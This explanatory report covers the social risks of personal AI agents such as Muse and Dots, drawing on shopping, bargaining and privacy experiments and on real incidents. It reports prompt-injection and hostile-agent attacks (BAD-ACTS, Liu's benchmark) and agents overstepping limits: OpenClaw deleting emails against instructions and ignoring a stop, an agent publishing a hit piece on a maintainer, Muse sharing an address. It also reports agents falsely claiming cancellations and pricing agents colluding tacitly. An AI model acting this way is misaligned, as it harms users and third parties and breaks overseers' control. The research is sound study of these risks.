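# Social risks of AI agents that act for people, and the taxonomies being drafted to classify them

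## How an AI agent differs from a chatbot, and whom it can harm

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. A chatbot answers in conversation and leaves any action to its user. In September 2026, Meta and OpenAI both began offering the public *personal AI agents*, which act for one individual across that person's own accounts. People now delegate errands that used to require them to read, click and sign, so a mistake that a chatbot's user might have caught on the screen can become an email, a contract or a charge on a card.

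The social risk of AI agents that act for people is the chance that their use harms people's finances, privacy, safety, choices or dealings with one another. This risk falls on users, their families and third parties, meaning people and businesses affected by an agent they neither use nor provide. Regulators, companies and technical bodies have begun to draft risk taxonomies, which are organized sets of categories for naming, comparing and testing for these risks. The taxonomies matter because testers tend to look for the harms that have a category.

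Chatbots and agents differ by degree. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) found no consensus on a definition of "agent" in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, their report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They proposed four properties that make a system more "agentic": it pursues more complex goals, copes with more complicated surroundings, plans and adapts by itself, and acts directly. The last property matters most for social risk, because a chatbot that advises a hacker or recommends a restaurant affects the world only through what the user decides to do.

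### The loop

Four UK regulators, responsible for competition, financial services, data protection and communications, coordinate their digital work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the core of an agent as one or more AI models, usually large language models like those behind ChatGPT, and ordinary software called scaffolding. A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffolding sends the model a prompt, converts the model's reply (a request to open a web page, say) into a command the browser accepts, and returns the result to the model as more text.

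The agent repeats this exchange. It takes a goal from the user, breaks it into smaller tasks, and calls a tool for the first one, such as a search or a calendar. It reads the result, stores what it may need later, revises the plan if something has gone wrong, and acts again until it finishes, gets stuck or needs the user's permission. A system is an agent in the DRCF's sense if it uses what it finds to choose and carry out its next action. Looking things up is not enough, since many chatbots can search the web.

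An agent remembers some information only as long as it is in the text the model is working on, and stores other information in a database that it can consult weeks later for a different task. This is convenient for the user, but it also means that a detail someone gave for one purpose stays available for others.

The more steps a task has, the more likely an agent is to make an error. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. A twenty-step task therefore succeeds about 82% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and about 36% of the time if each is 95% reliable. Real agents notice and fix some of their own errors, which improves these odds, but some errors, such as sending a faulty email, usually can't be undone.

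In 2024, when Toner and colleagues asked an agent to reserve a book at a particular library branch, it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Agents have improved a great deal since. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that people find simple, humans scored 92% and GPT-4 with plug-ins scored 15% in the original 2023 study. By March 2026, the DRCF reported that several systems scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Better agents make fewer mistakes per errand, but people will trust them with more errands as a result, so total harm could rise or fall.

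### Five levels of autonomy

The DRCF also sorts AI services by how much they do unaided. A *tool*, the lowest level, does what the user asks in the moment, such as summarising a document, and has no memory and no effect outside the conversation. An *assistant* can plan a few steps, consult a calendar or a search engine and propose what to do next, but it leaves the user to act. An *operator* completes a bounded job, such as submitting an expense claim, once the user has authorised it, and handles routine exceptions along the way.

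A *collaborator* starts and coordinates work without constant prompting. It stays within set limits and needs a person's approval for high-impact decisions. The *autonomous actor*, the highest level, makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help, perhaps with a budget limit and a kill switch.

In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant and operator levels and described the top two levels as still largely theoretical. That assessment soon looked dated, because the two products that Meta and OpenAI released six months later come close to the DRCF's description of a collaborator. They keep working after the user has closed the app, make unprompted suggestions, and wait for approval before certain actions.

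### Muse and Dots

Meta released its personal AI agent, Muse, to adults in the United States on 8 September 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Associated Press). Users write to it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and most of what it does is free. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, it can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate, for instance to get a better price for a user's car or to lower a bill. It pays through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a single-use card number. Before the launch, Gangwar (2026) reported in *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* that Muse would also track expenses in users' bank accounts.

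Muse runs on an isolated computer in the cloud, which also holds the user's data and logins. A second agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Users choose which apps to connect and, for email, whether Muse may only read it or also send it.

Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the agent's arrival in the European Union on 7 December.

OpenAI followed Meta on 29 September with Dots. Each "dot" works on its own cloud computer, which includes a browser, and users can link it to over 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). At first, a personal account needed a subscription starting at $100 a month. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended Dots to its $20 plan on 2 December. In the United States, a dot can now also check out in online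 shops, with the user approving every purchase. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that finds that the price of a television its user bought has dropped by $300 and starts a refund request once the user agrees. In another example, a dot finds a clash at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts of volunteers who did not sign up for a dot themselves.

Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), an article on a security news site, sets out the rules from OpenAI's help pages. A dot may log in to a website with a saved password once the user approves. It then stays signed in until the session expires, so the approval also covers later visits. OpenAI says the AI model never sees passwords kept in the 1Password manager. The dot should ask before making a payment or booking, and users must perform the most sensitive actions, such as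 transferring money, themselves. OpenAI limits Dots to people aged 18 and over, as Meta does with Muse. Muse's users can tell it to forget specific things, while users of Dots cannot currently view or delete individual memories.

These are mostly the companies' own descriptions. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would not give either agent his email, banking details or health records. He feared that outsiders could exploit the agents or that the agents would exceed their users' instructions. The first risk is called prompt injection, where someone puts instructions in a web page or email so that an agent will read and follow them. OpenAI says, in help text quoted by Xcelcor, that its defences reduce this risk but "do not eliminate it".

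### What changes when a system acts

If a chatbot recommends the wrong train, its user may well notice before buying a ticket. An agent that makes the same mistake may buy the ticket before the user has a chance to catch it.

An agent's speed further reduces the time a user has to step in. The DRCF points out that an agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, which makes it hard for a user to follow. Companies respond with approval requests and activity logs, but a log helps only after the agent has acted, and a request protects only a user who reads it. Someone who has approved forty harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it. This is over-reliance, which means deferring to an agent so readily that its errors go unnoticed, and it develops most easily with agents that are usually right.

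Broad access also increases the harm an agent can do. An agent with an inbox, a calendar and a payment card can use information from one when acting in another. In an example from the DRCF, an agent that manages an inbox inadvertently passes on login details or confidential emails. Broad access makes prompt injection more serious too, because whoever hijacks the agent may reach any account the user has connected.

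An agent can also harm people who receive its messages. Unlike the user, they have no settings, no history of the agent's actions and not even a nominal agreement with the provider, and they may not know that an agent wrote to them.

Many concerns about chatbots also apply to agents. Agents built on language models still state falsehoods, reproduce biases from their training data, gather personal information and work in ways that are hard to explain. Toner and colleagues add that users may lose skills and become dependent. Some of these problems get worse in an agent. For example, an agent that invents a price may treat it as fact and base its next ten steps on it, whereas a chatbot would only state it.

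### A birthday party for under $300

Suppose a parent asks a personal AI agent to arrange a child's tenth birthday party for under $300. This is delegation, because the parent gives the agent authority to decide and act within limits. Some limits are stated (the $300) and others are only implied (a venue that suits ten-year-olds). The agent then works through five steps.

1. **It reads the calendar and contacts** to find a free Saturday and the classmates' families. On the way it may pass a custody schedule or a doctor's appointment. The parent and the child stand to lose privacy, and so do the other families, whose numbers and addresses are in the contacts.

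2. **It messages the other families.** If it picks the wrong recipient, a stranger learns where the child will be and when. If it fails to match a name, one family hears about the party from everyone else, and the parent, in whose name the messages went out, gets the blame.

3. **It records allergies.** An omission here could put a guest in hospital. Even an accurate record can wrong the guest's family. Contextual integrity, an account of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that privacy is kept when information flows as the norms of its original setting allow. A mother who mentions her son's nut allergy expects it to reach the kitchen. She does not expect it to stay in another household's agent and turn up in some later, unrelated task.

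4. **It accepts a venue's terms.** The venue's website may contain a dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as an extra party host that the form adds unless the customer objects. The parent may end up with a minimum headcount or a deposit that the venue keeps. The venue is exposed too: an agent might reserve several places while it compares them, or the parent might later deny having agreed to anything.

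5. **It pays the deposit.** The deposit may fit under $300 when the full bill does not, and the parent discovers this on the day. If the parent disputes the charge, the venue can lose the money after turning other customers away. Both will want redress, the means by which a harmed person gets a correction, a refund or compensation, and it is not obvious whom either should ask.

Meta says Muse would pause for approval before emailing invitations and before making the payment. To read the contacts, it needs only a permission that the parent may have granted weeks earlier. Meta advertises Muse's ability to remember friends' dietary restrictions, such as allergies, before it sends the invitations as a convenience. Nobody asks the guests for permission, so the approvals protect the parent's email and money better than the guests' health information.

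Suppose a guest has an allergic reaction. The reaction is the *impact*, the harm that follows. The *event* is what the agent did, which was to send the venue a guest list that left out the allergy. The *cause* is whatever set the incident off. The agent may have misread a reply, it may have followed a hidden instruction on the venue's booking page to leave the special requests blank, or the parent may have given it an out-of-date list. An engineer needs to know which of these happened to prevent a repeat, while the guest's family needs someone to answer for the reaction whatever the cause. In a taxonomy that sorts by cause, the incident could fall into any of three categories, while in one that sorts by impact, it would fall into the same category each time.

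## Experiments with agents that shop, negotiate and send messages

When an agent buys the wrong thing, the cause is rarely clear from the receipt. The agent may have misjudged the options, the shop may have steered it, or a stranger may have hidden instructions on the page. To separate these causes, researchers build their own shops, change one thing at a time and run the same errand repeatedly. These experiments can show what influences an agent's choice, but not how often real shoppers end up worse off.

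### What an agent picks from a page

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop that showed an agent eight products in two rows of four. They copied the products from Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. In 500 trials per category, they shuffled the positions, slightly changed prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly added a "Sponsored" label, an "Overall Pick" label or a warning that few were left. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash and had deliberately vague instructions to find a good product for a typical person.

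The analysis gives each product *j* a score *U*, which adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews. The chance that the agent picks product *j* is then

*P*(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ),

where the sum runs over all eight products. A label that adds β to the score multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, "Overall Pick" added 1.06, so it multiplied the odds by about 2.9. The table shows what several changes did to a product that started with a 10% chance.

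| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents discounted advertising but gave weight to the shop's own endorsement, although the shop also has an interest in what they buy. Position mattered even more for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. With these models, a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price without losing sales. An instruction to ignore position barely reduced the effect. The bias remained when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain ranked list of product data, so it doesn't come from how the models read screenshots.

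Some errors were more basic. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. Sellers could also increase their sales by tailoring product descriptions to the agents. The researchers had a second AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The rewrite made no significant difference in three quarters of cases, but in the rest it sharply raised the product's share of sales, once by 23.6 percentage points.

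A bias in a popular agent may matter more than the same bias in a person, because it affects everyone who uses the agent. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while the other two agents chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands never sold. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top row, which would have suddenly shifted sales between real businesses.

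The vague request probably exaggerates these effects. When the researchers told the agents to prioritise price, the agents paid less attention to endorsements, though some position bias remained. The experiment also had no human comparison group, and people favour the top of a page too. *A Cue's Hidden Price*, published in October 2026, suggests that the problem has persisted since the 2025 models. It found that AI shoppers still strongly favour whatever comes first.

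### Agents on both sides of the counter

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft simulation, businesses had agents too. Up to 100 customer agents searched among up to 300 business agents for a Mexican meal or a contractor. They asked the business agents questions, received offers and paid with simulated money. Each customer wanted particular items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating.

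The researchers scored a purchase as its value to the customer minus its price. The value was twice the average price of the items if the business met every requirement, and zero otherwise. For example, a customer who paid $20 for a meal with an average price of $20 gained $20 if it was the right meal and lost $20 if it wasn't.

When the software gave each agent the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results lowered the gain further. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 cut it by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a handful of businesses, no matter how many were available.

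The agents also favored the first of three offers, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, but that range doesn't hold for every model. When looking for a contractor, GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time, a 4.5-fold advantage. Even that would give businesses a reason to invest in faster responses rather than better offers. A marketplace might weaken the effect by releasing all offers at once, so this is partly a problem of market design.

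Some businesses in the simulation cheated by adding fake awards, fake reviews, scare stories about rivals or prompt injections to their descriptions. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did influence GPT-4o and two small open models, which often sent all their payments to the cheating business when it used prompt injections.

### Do dark patterns work on software?

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, found that agents did not ignore manipulative designs such as countdown timers and guilt-tripping buttons, even though these exploit human haste and embarrassment. They gave agents 700 tasks, 600 on websites generated for the study and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Each site contained a dark pattern that a careful visitor could avoid, such as a pre-ticked box for premium shipping.

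Six agents fell for 60% to 79% of the dark patterns on the generated sites and 55% to 71% on the copies of real ones. The researchers also recruited 200 people, who fell for 31% and 33%, respectively. Without the dark patterns, the agents completed nearly every task on the generated sites and made none of the unwanted choices. The gap between agents and people was widest for signs of popularity, such as a notice that many others are viewing the item. These swayed people 18% of the time and agents 60% to 94% of the time. People missed 55% of the costs and extras slipped into the order, slightly more than the best agent did.

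In *DECEPTICON*, larger models and models with more time to reason fell for dark patterns more often. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed a pop-up urging it to buy a particular air fryer. With little time to reason, it dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different fryer. When given more time, it reconsidered the pop-up as a possible sign of quality and bought the advertised one. The smallest model completed only 12% of its tasks and fell for 39% of the dark patterns, so it did neither in about half its attempts. It may have avoided some dark patterns only because it failed to make progress on the task, which could explain part of the trend.

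A newer test points the other way. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, built nine mock marketplaces and wrote 52 shopping requests, each with exactly one best answer among about 70 products. They ran every request in two versions of the marketplace, with the same products at the same prices. One version was neutral. The other used eight common sales techniques:

- advertisements in prominent places
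- rankings that favour the platform's preferred products
- costs that appear late
- discounts measured against a reference price
- preselected extras
- urgency and popularity cues
- badges and reviews that build trust
- extra effort for some choices

None of these techniques involved a false fact about a product, and the agent could find everything it needed before paying.

Across five families of models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% in the other version. The strongest model in this comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol with little reasoning, fell from 91% to 54%. On the general retail site, advertisements alone cut its score from 100% to 63%, and all eight techniques together cut it to 52%. Its score recovered to 90% when the model reasoned for longer. Several older models, up to GPT-5, never found the best product there at low reasoning effort.

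Resistance to steering has therefore improved with capability, at least in the newest models. *DECEPTICON* tested no model newer than GPT-5, and it measured whether a dark pattern worked, not whether the agent found the best product. The two results can therefore both be right, but the 2026 result is a better guide to agents now on sale.

The problem returned when Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, now reasoning at length, a larger catalogue of 2,112 products spread over 88 pages. It found the best product 90% of the time in the neutral version, but in none of 50 attempts in the other version. In each of those 50 attempts, it settled for an acceptable product on the first page. That is a sensible way to shop if the first page is a fair sample of the catalogue, but the shop chooses which products appear there.

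The agents also acted on priorities that users had not given them. When a user asked for a laptop that was light and had a long battery life, without ranking the two, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to favour whichever quality the user mentioned first. It bought the best product it had seen on that quality in 45 of 50 attempts with one word order and 41 of 50 with the other.

Li and colleagues partly fixed this by making the agent write down the user's criteria before browsing and giving it a tool to check its evidence before paying. In the large catalogue, GPT-5.6 Sol then found the best product in 12 of 15 attempts, compared with 2 of 15 when it was given the same advice only as written instructions. The fix made errands take 2.6 times as long, which may put off providers that pay for the computing.

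These figures overstate the damage to a typical shopper. Buying the second-best laptop counts as a failure, just as buying a terrible one does, and few real shops use all eight techniques at full strength on every search. Li and colleagues call their main condition a stress test. The experiment does show that an agent can follow the user's instructions and break no rules, and still buy what the shop wanted to sell, even when the shop tells it nothing false.

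An agent's provider may also profit from what the user buys. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, who chose among e-books, some of which were randomly assigned to be sponsored. People chose the sponsored books far more often when a chatbot actively recommended them than when they were placed prominently in search results. When the researchers then offered a dollar in place of the book, the persuaded group was not significantly less likely to keep the book, so the chatbot changed what people chose without producing measurable regret. The participants still made the final choice themselves, whereas an agent whose provider sells advertising could order a sponsored product without persuading the user first.

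### Bargaining through a weaker model

In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models trade their belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what price, and how they liked to bargain. Each person got a budget of $100. The agents then haggled on the company's messaging system, and nobody could step in or approve a deal.

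Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Opus. Employees handed over the goods in only one market, an all-Opus one, where agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

People whose agent ran on Haiku, the weaker model, got worse terms than people whose agent ran on Opus. Opus users closed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

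Hardly any participants noticed a difference between the models' deals. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance could easily produce that split, though a sample this small could also miss a modest preference. These people saw the results of all four markets before they answered, while someone with a single agent in a real market has nothing to compare its deals with.

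Users could not make up the difference by telling their agents to bargain hard. Those agents did not get significantly better prices, although Anthropic notes that an earlier study found that prompting does matter. If providers reserve their best models for expensive subscriptions, bargaining between agents could transfer a few dollars per deal from users on cheaper plans to users on expensive ones.

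*Project Deal* is unusual in using real people and real goods, but the participants were volunteers from one AI company, trading cheap things with colleagues. Trades in the two mixed markets didn't count, so nobody lost money to a stronger model. The real market had some mishaps. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another agent, while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with a dog, made up a detail about having just moved into a new home. The false detail was harmless in this case, but the agent sent it on a real person's behalf.

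### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Sellers, too, can use agents to set prices. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle and each chooses a high or a low price every week. If both choose the high price, each earns $60 a week. If one undercuts the other, it earns $100 that week. If both choose the low price, each earns $20. A shop that thinks only about this week will undercut.

Now suppose each shop expects the other to answer a price cut by charging the low price from then on. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be what a dollar next week is worth to a shop today. Keeping the price high is worth 60/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 100 + 20δ/(1 − δ). The high price is the better choice if

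δ ≥ (100 − 60)/(100 − 20) = 0.5.

Two patient shops can both keep their prices high without communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion, and customers pay as they would to a cartel. Automated pricing makes it easier because a program can monitor a rival's prices constantly and respond within minutes, so a shop that undercuts its rival earns extra profit only briefly.

Earlier research used Q-learning, in which a program tries out prices, records the resulting profit and gradually favours the most profitable prices. Two such programs can learn that price cuts lead to retaliation and stop making them, even if nobody programmed either one to retaliate. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews studies in which independent programs reached prices above the competitive level without communicating, though the outcome depended on timing and on what each program could observe.

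Q-learning programs often need long training, and rivals may be able to exploit them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that language models revived the question of algorithmic collusion because they avoid these obstacles and work from instructions in ordinary language. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer showed in 2024 that agents built on language models could also keep prices up without being told to collude. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers. The model that explained its pricing most accurately still kept prices above the competitive level in both, so reading an agent's reasoning is not enough to prevent collusion.

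It is less clear whether this would happen outside the laboratory. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets, while real companies use different models with private instructions and unequal information. Coordination can fail if a rival doesn't retaliate as expected or doesn't see a price cut. Researchers have begun to study such mixed markets, for instance in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). The UK's competition authority is already concerned about price coordination, but these experiments show only that it is possible and don't measure its effect on real prices.

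*Institutional AI* also describes a 2026 study by Affonso in which a platform and its sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of shopping agents. Their strategies complemented each other and left consumers worse off, again without any agreement. A buyer's agent that favours top-row and endorsed products is an obvious target.

### Personal data on an ordinary errand

An agent has to disclose a name to book a flight, but it may also disclose details the booking doesn't need. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tests for this by giving agents a fictional user with 12 personal details, including a passport number, a Social Security number and a health condition. The agents had to share only what each service needed and ask before sharing two particular details. Liu wrote 192 booking situations, from restaurant tables to rented flats, and ran each one first in a plain version and then with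 one change at a time. The test covered 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The most damaging change was adding two boxes, marked as recommended, to the booking form. The share of bookings in which the agent gave away an unnecessary detail rose from 2.4% to 58%, and the share in which it gave away a sensitive one, such as the user's Social Security number or health condition, rose from 1.9% to 24%. No one had attacked the agent; it was filling in a form, as people do, with access to the user's whole file.

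Prompt injection also worked. On some pages, Liu placed a review that asked AI assistants to write two personal details in the notes to the provider. At least one of those details reached the provider in 41% of attempts, compared with 0.7% without the review.

The most common breach, in 22% of the plain bookings, was sharing a detail without asking when the user had wanted to approve it first. The service nearly always needed the detail, so users lost control over the decision more than they lost privacy. When Liu hid reviews, promotional labels and optional boxes from one model, unnecessary disclosures fell from 8.8% of bookings to 0.3%, but the agent still skipped questions it should have asked. Asking constantly wouldn't solve the problem either, since the models that served their users best asked fewer unnecessary questions.

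Liu also had agents try to cancel subscriptions on websites that made cancelling difficult. In 184 of the 440 failed attempts, the agent told the user that the subscription was cancelled, so the user would keep paying for a service they believed they had left. Three weak models produced most of these false reports, and nine of the 17 models cancelled successfully every time.

Sponsored labels had a strong effect in *CAVEAT* but little in Liu's study, where they raised purchases of the promoted product from 11% to 12%. This is possibly because Liu's users gave a clear rule, to take the cheapest option that met their requirements, and there were only six options, all with visible prices. If so, precise instructions could give people some protection, but Liu did not test that explanation.

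The best model got everything right in 82% of bookings and the worst in 2%. Liu tested no closed commercial models and mostly switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the rates may well be too high for the agents that companies now sell. The comparisons are more reliable than the rates because the two versions of each booking differed in only one way.

### When one agent corrupts the others

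Personal agents increasingly deal with other agents, some of which may be hostile. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) studied the worst case with a test called BAD-ACTS. They simulated five teams of cooperating agents, including a travel planner and a personal assistant, and made one agent in each team hostile. That agent had to keep doing its normal job while persuading the others to take one of 238 harmful actions, such as buying things without permission, sending messages in the user's name, deleting files or passing on private information.

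Depending on the model, the attack worked for 40% to 82% of the harmful actions. The researchers compromised each agent in turn and counted an action as achieved if any of them managed it, so this is close to an upper limit. The figure also assumes that the attacker already controls one of the agents. When the attacker could only tamper with what the agents' tools returned, which is closer to what a stranger with a web page can do, the rate was 14% to 59%. Adding an agent that monitored the team's messages and stopped the work when it saw something suspicious cut successful attacks by a quarter to nearly two thirds.

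The teams did worse on actions that only agents can take, such as deleting files, than on offensive text or impersonation. Nöther and colleagues conclude that safety training designed for conversation does not automatically carry over to actions.

### Simulated money, older models and absent victims

Except in the one market where Anthropic honoured the deals, the agents in these experiments spent no real money. A simulated customer can't return a laptop, dispute a charge or leave an angry review, so the experiments can't show how much of their losses people would recover. The simulated shops were also mostly fixed, whereas real platforms would adapt once many of their customers were agents. They might design pages to exploit agents, block them, or compete to be the shop that agents can trust.

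Companies have since replaced most of the models in these tests, including all three that Allouah and colleagues relied on for their main results, and *CAVEAT* shows how much can change between model generations. A failure rate from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about an agent installed today. Recurring weaknesses, such as a preference for whichever option comes first, are better evidence because several teams found them with different models and shops.

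No experiment harmed a real person, as research ethics requires. The leaked Social Security numbers and the recipients of unauthorised messages were invented. Researchers counted disclosures and bad purchases but not the consequences these could have, such as identity theft, a missed rent payment or a quarrel with a friend.

None of these studies tested Muse or Dots as people use them, so they can't show how many bad purchases the requests for approval would stop. Only Liu's benchmark let an agent consult a user, and that user was a program that always answered correctly, however often it was asked.

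## Incidents and observed use of agents people already have

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let the AI agent Muse deal with the buyers. Within a day, Muse had agreed on a price with a stranger, given him Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb wasn't there and didn't know anyone was coming. Robb and the buyer eventually made amends, and Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong, according to Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*.

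It is less clear whether Muse broke its own rules. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) reports Meta's claim that Muse usually asks for permission. While Meta was still investigating, Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Muse might have overstepped its permissions or acted on an authorization it already had. If Muse overstepped, Meta has a defect to repair. The problem is harder to fix if Robb authorized the deal without foreseeing what he was agreeing to.

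A seller who offers pickup eventually has to give out an address, but Robb did not get to choose whom to tell or when. The buyer also made a pointless trip because of a false message. The agents in Liu's simulated bookings often failed to ask first, too.

### An instruction the agent lost

Summer Yue directs research at Meta on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. Early in 2026 she tested OpenClaw, agent software that people run on their own computers, as a way to manage her email. For weeks it did well on a small test inbox. In February she connected it to her main inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to," as TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions* (2026) quotes her.

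The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue used her phone to tell it to stop, but it didn't, so she had to run to the computer it was on and shut down its processes.

The likely cause is context compaction. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a long job fills that space, the agent replaces older text with a shorter version. Yue thought that her main inbox was big enough to trigger compaction and that her instruction was lost in the process. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files.

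Yue first tried the agent on a small, unimportant inbox, as a careful user should, but the trial misled her because an inbox that size never triggered the failure. Compaction compresses instructions along with the rest of the conversation. A limit that the software enforces, such as permission to read email but not delete it, would have survived. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent afterwards wrote "I violated it. You're right to be upset," and promised that it wouldn't happen again. Such a promise is only text, and doesn't by itself change what the agent will do next time.

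### An attack on a volunteer

Unlike Yue, Scott Shambaugh had not chosen to use an agent. He is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library for Python with about 130 million downloads a month. Part of his work is to review code changes that outsiders propose. After a surge of poor AI-generated proposals, the project began to require that each change have a human who could show that they understood it. jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's explanation of this rule.

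In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun, apparently an OpenClaw agent, proposed a small speed improvement to the project's code on GitHub. Moth's *An AI Agent Got Its Code Rejected* reports that Shambaugh closed the proposal within 40 minutes and that the agent published a blog post about him within hours. The agent had looked into his background, and it accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". Willison's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) describes how the agent then replied to the rejection with a link to the post. The agent needed only a GitHub account and a website to do this.

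How much the agent did by itself is open to doubt. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* follows Shambaugh in treating it as fully autonomous. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is more sceptical about such agents in general, and notes that people were responsible for much of the supposedly impressive AI behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for agents. But even if a person prompted the attack, software that does the research and writing makes it much easier to retaliate against a stranger over a few lines of code.

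Shambaugh replied on his own blog, and his post reached a large audience, which most targets would not have. An OpenClaw agent runs on its operator's machine, so he had no company in Meta's position to complain to. He warned that attacks like this could damage someone's reputation when they apply for a job. An applicant may never learn what an employer has read.

### Shops that never signed up

Amazon's Buy for Me shows products from other companies' websites in Amazon's search results. When a customer taps the button, an AI agent places the order on the other shop's site, using the customer's payment and delivery details. The customer has asked for this, but the shop may not know about it. Amazon told KESQ, a California news station, that it had "proactively introduced" several shops that it thought would benefit, and that owners could opt out.

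Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business, noticed a flurry of orders around Christmas 2025 from gibberish email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reports that people then began to complain because an experimental AI tool had written Amazon's listings and made mistakes. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a stationer that received dozens of orders for a stress ball it doesn't sell. Another owner, Angie Chua, had to refund orders for items that didn't exist.

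The shops had to deal with customers who blamed them for someone else's errors, and had to email Amazon to leave the programme. Modern Retail (2026) found that incomplete listings with jumbled titles and descriptions remained even after Amazon told Chua it had removed her products. Chua worried that these listings would draw searches away from her own site.

The sums may be small. Amanda Stewart, who sells children's clothing, found 4,000 of her products on Amazon but had received only about 16 orders through Buy for Me since November, The Decoder reports. Amazon says the programme brings small businesses new customers, and for some it probably does. The owners mostly object to losing control. Amazon decided for them where their products would be sold, but they still have to answer for what their listings promise and deal with the buyer if something goes wrong.

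### Whose permission counts?

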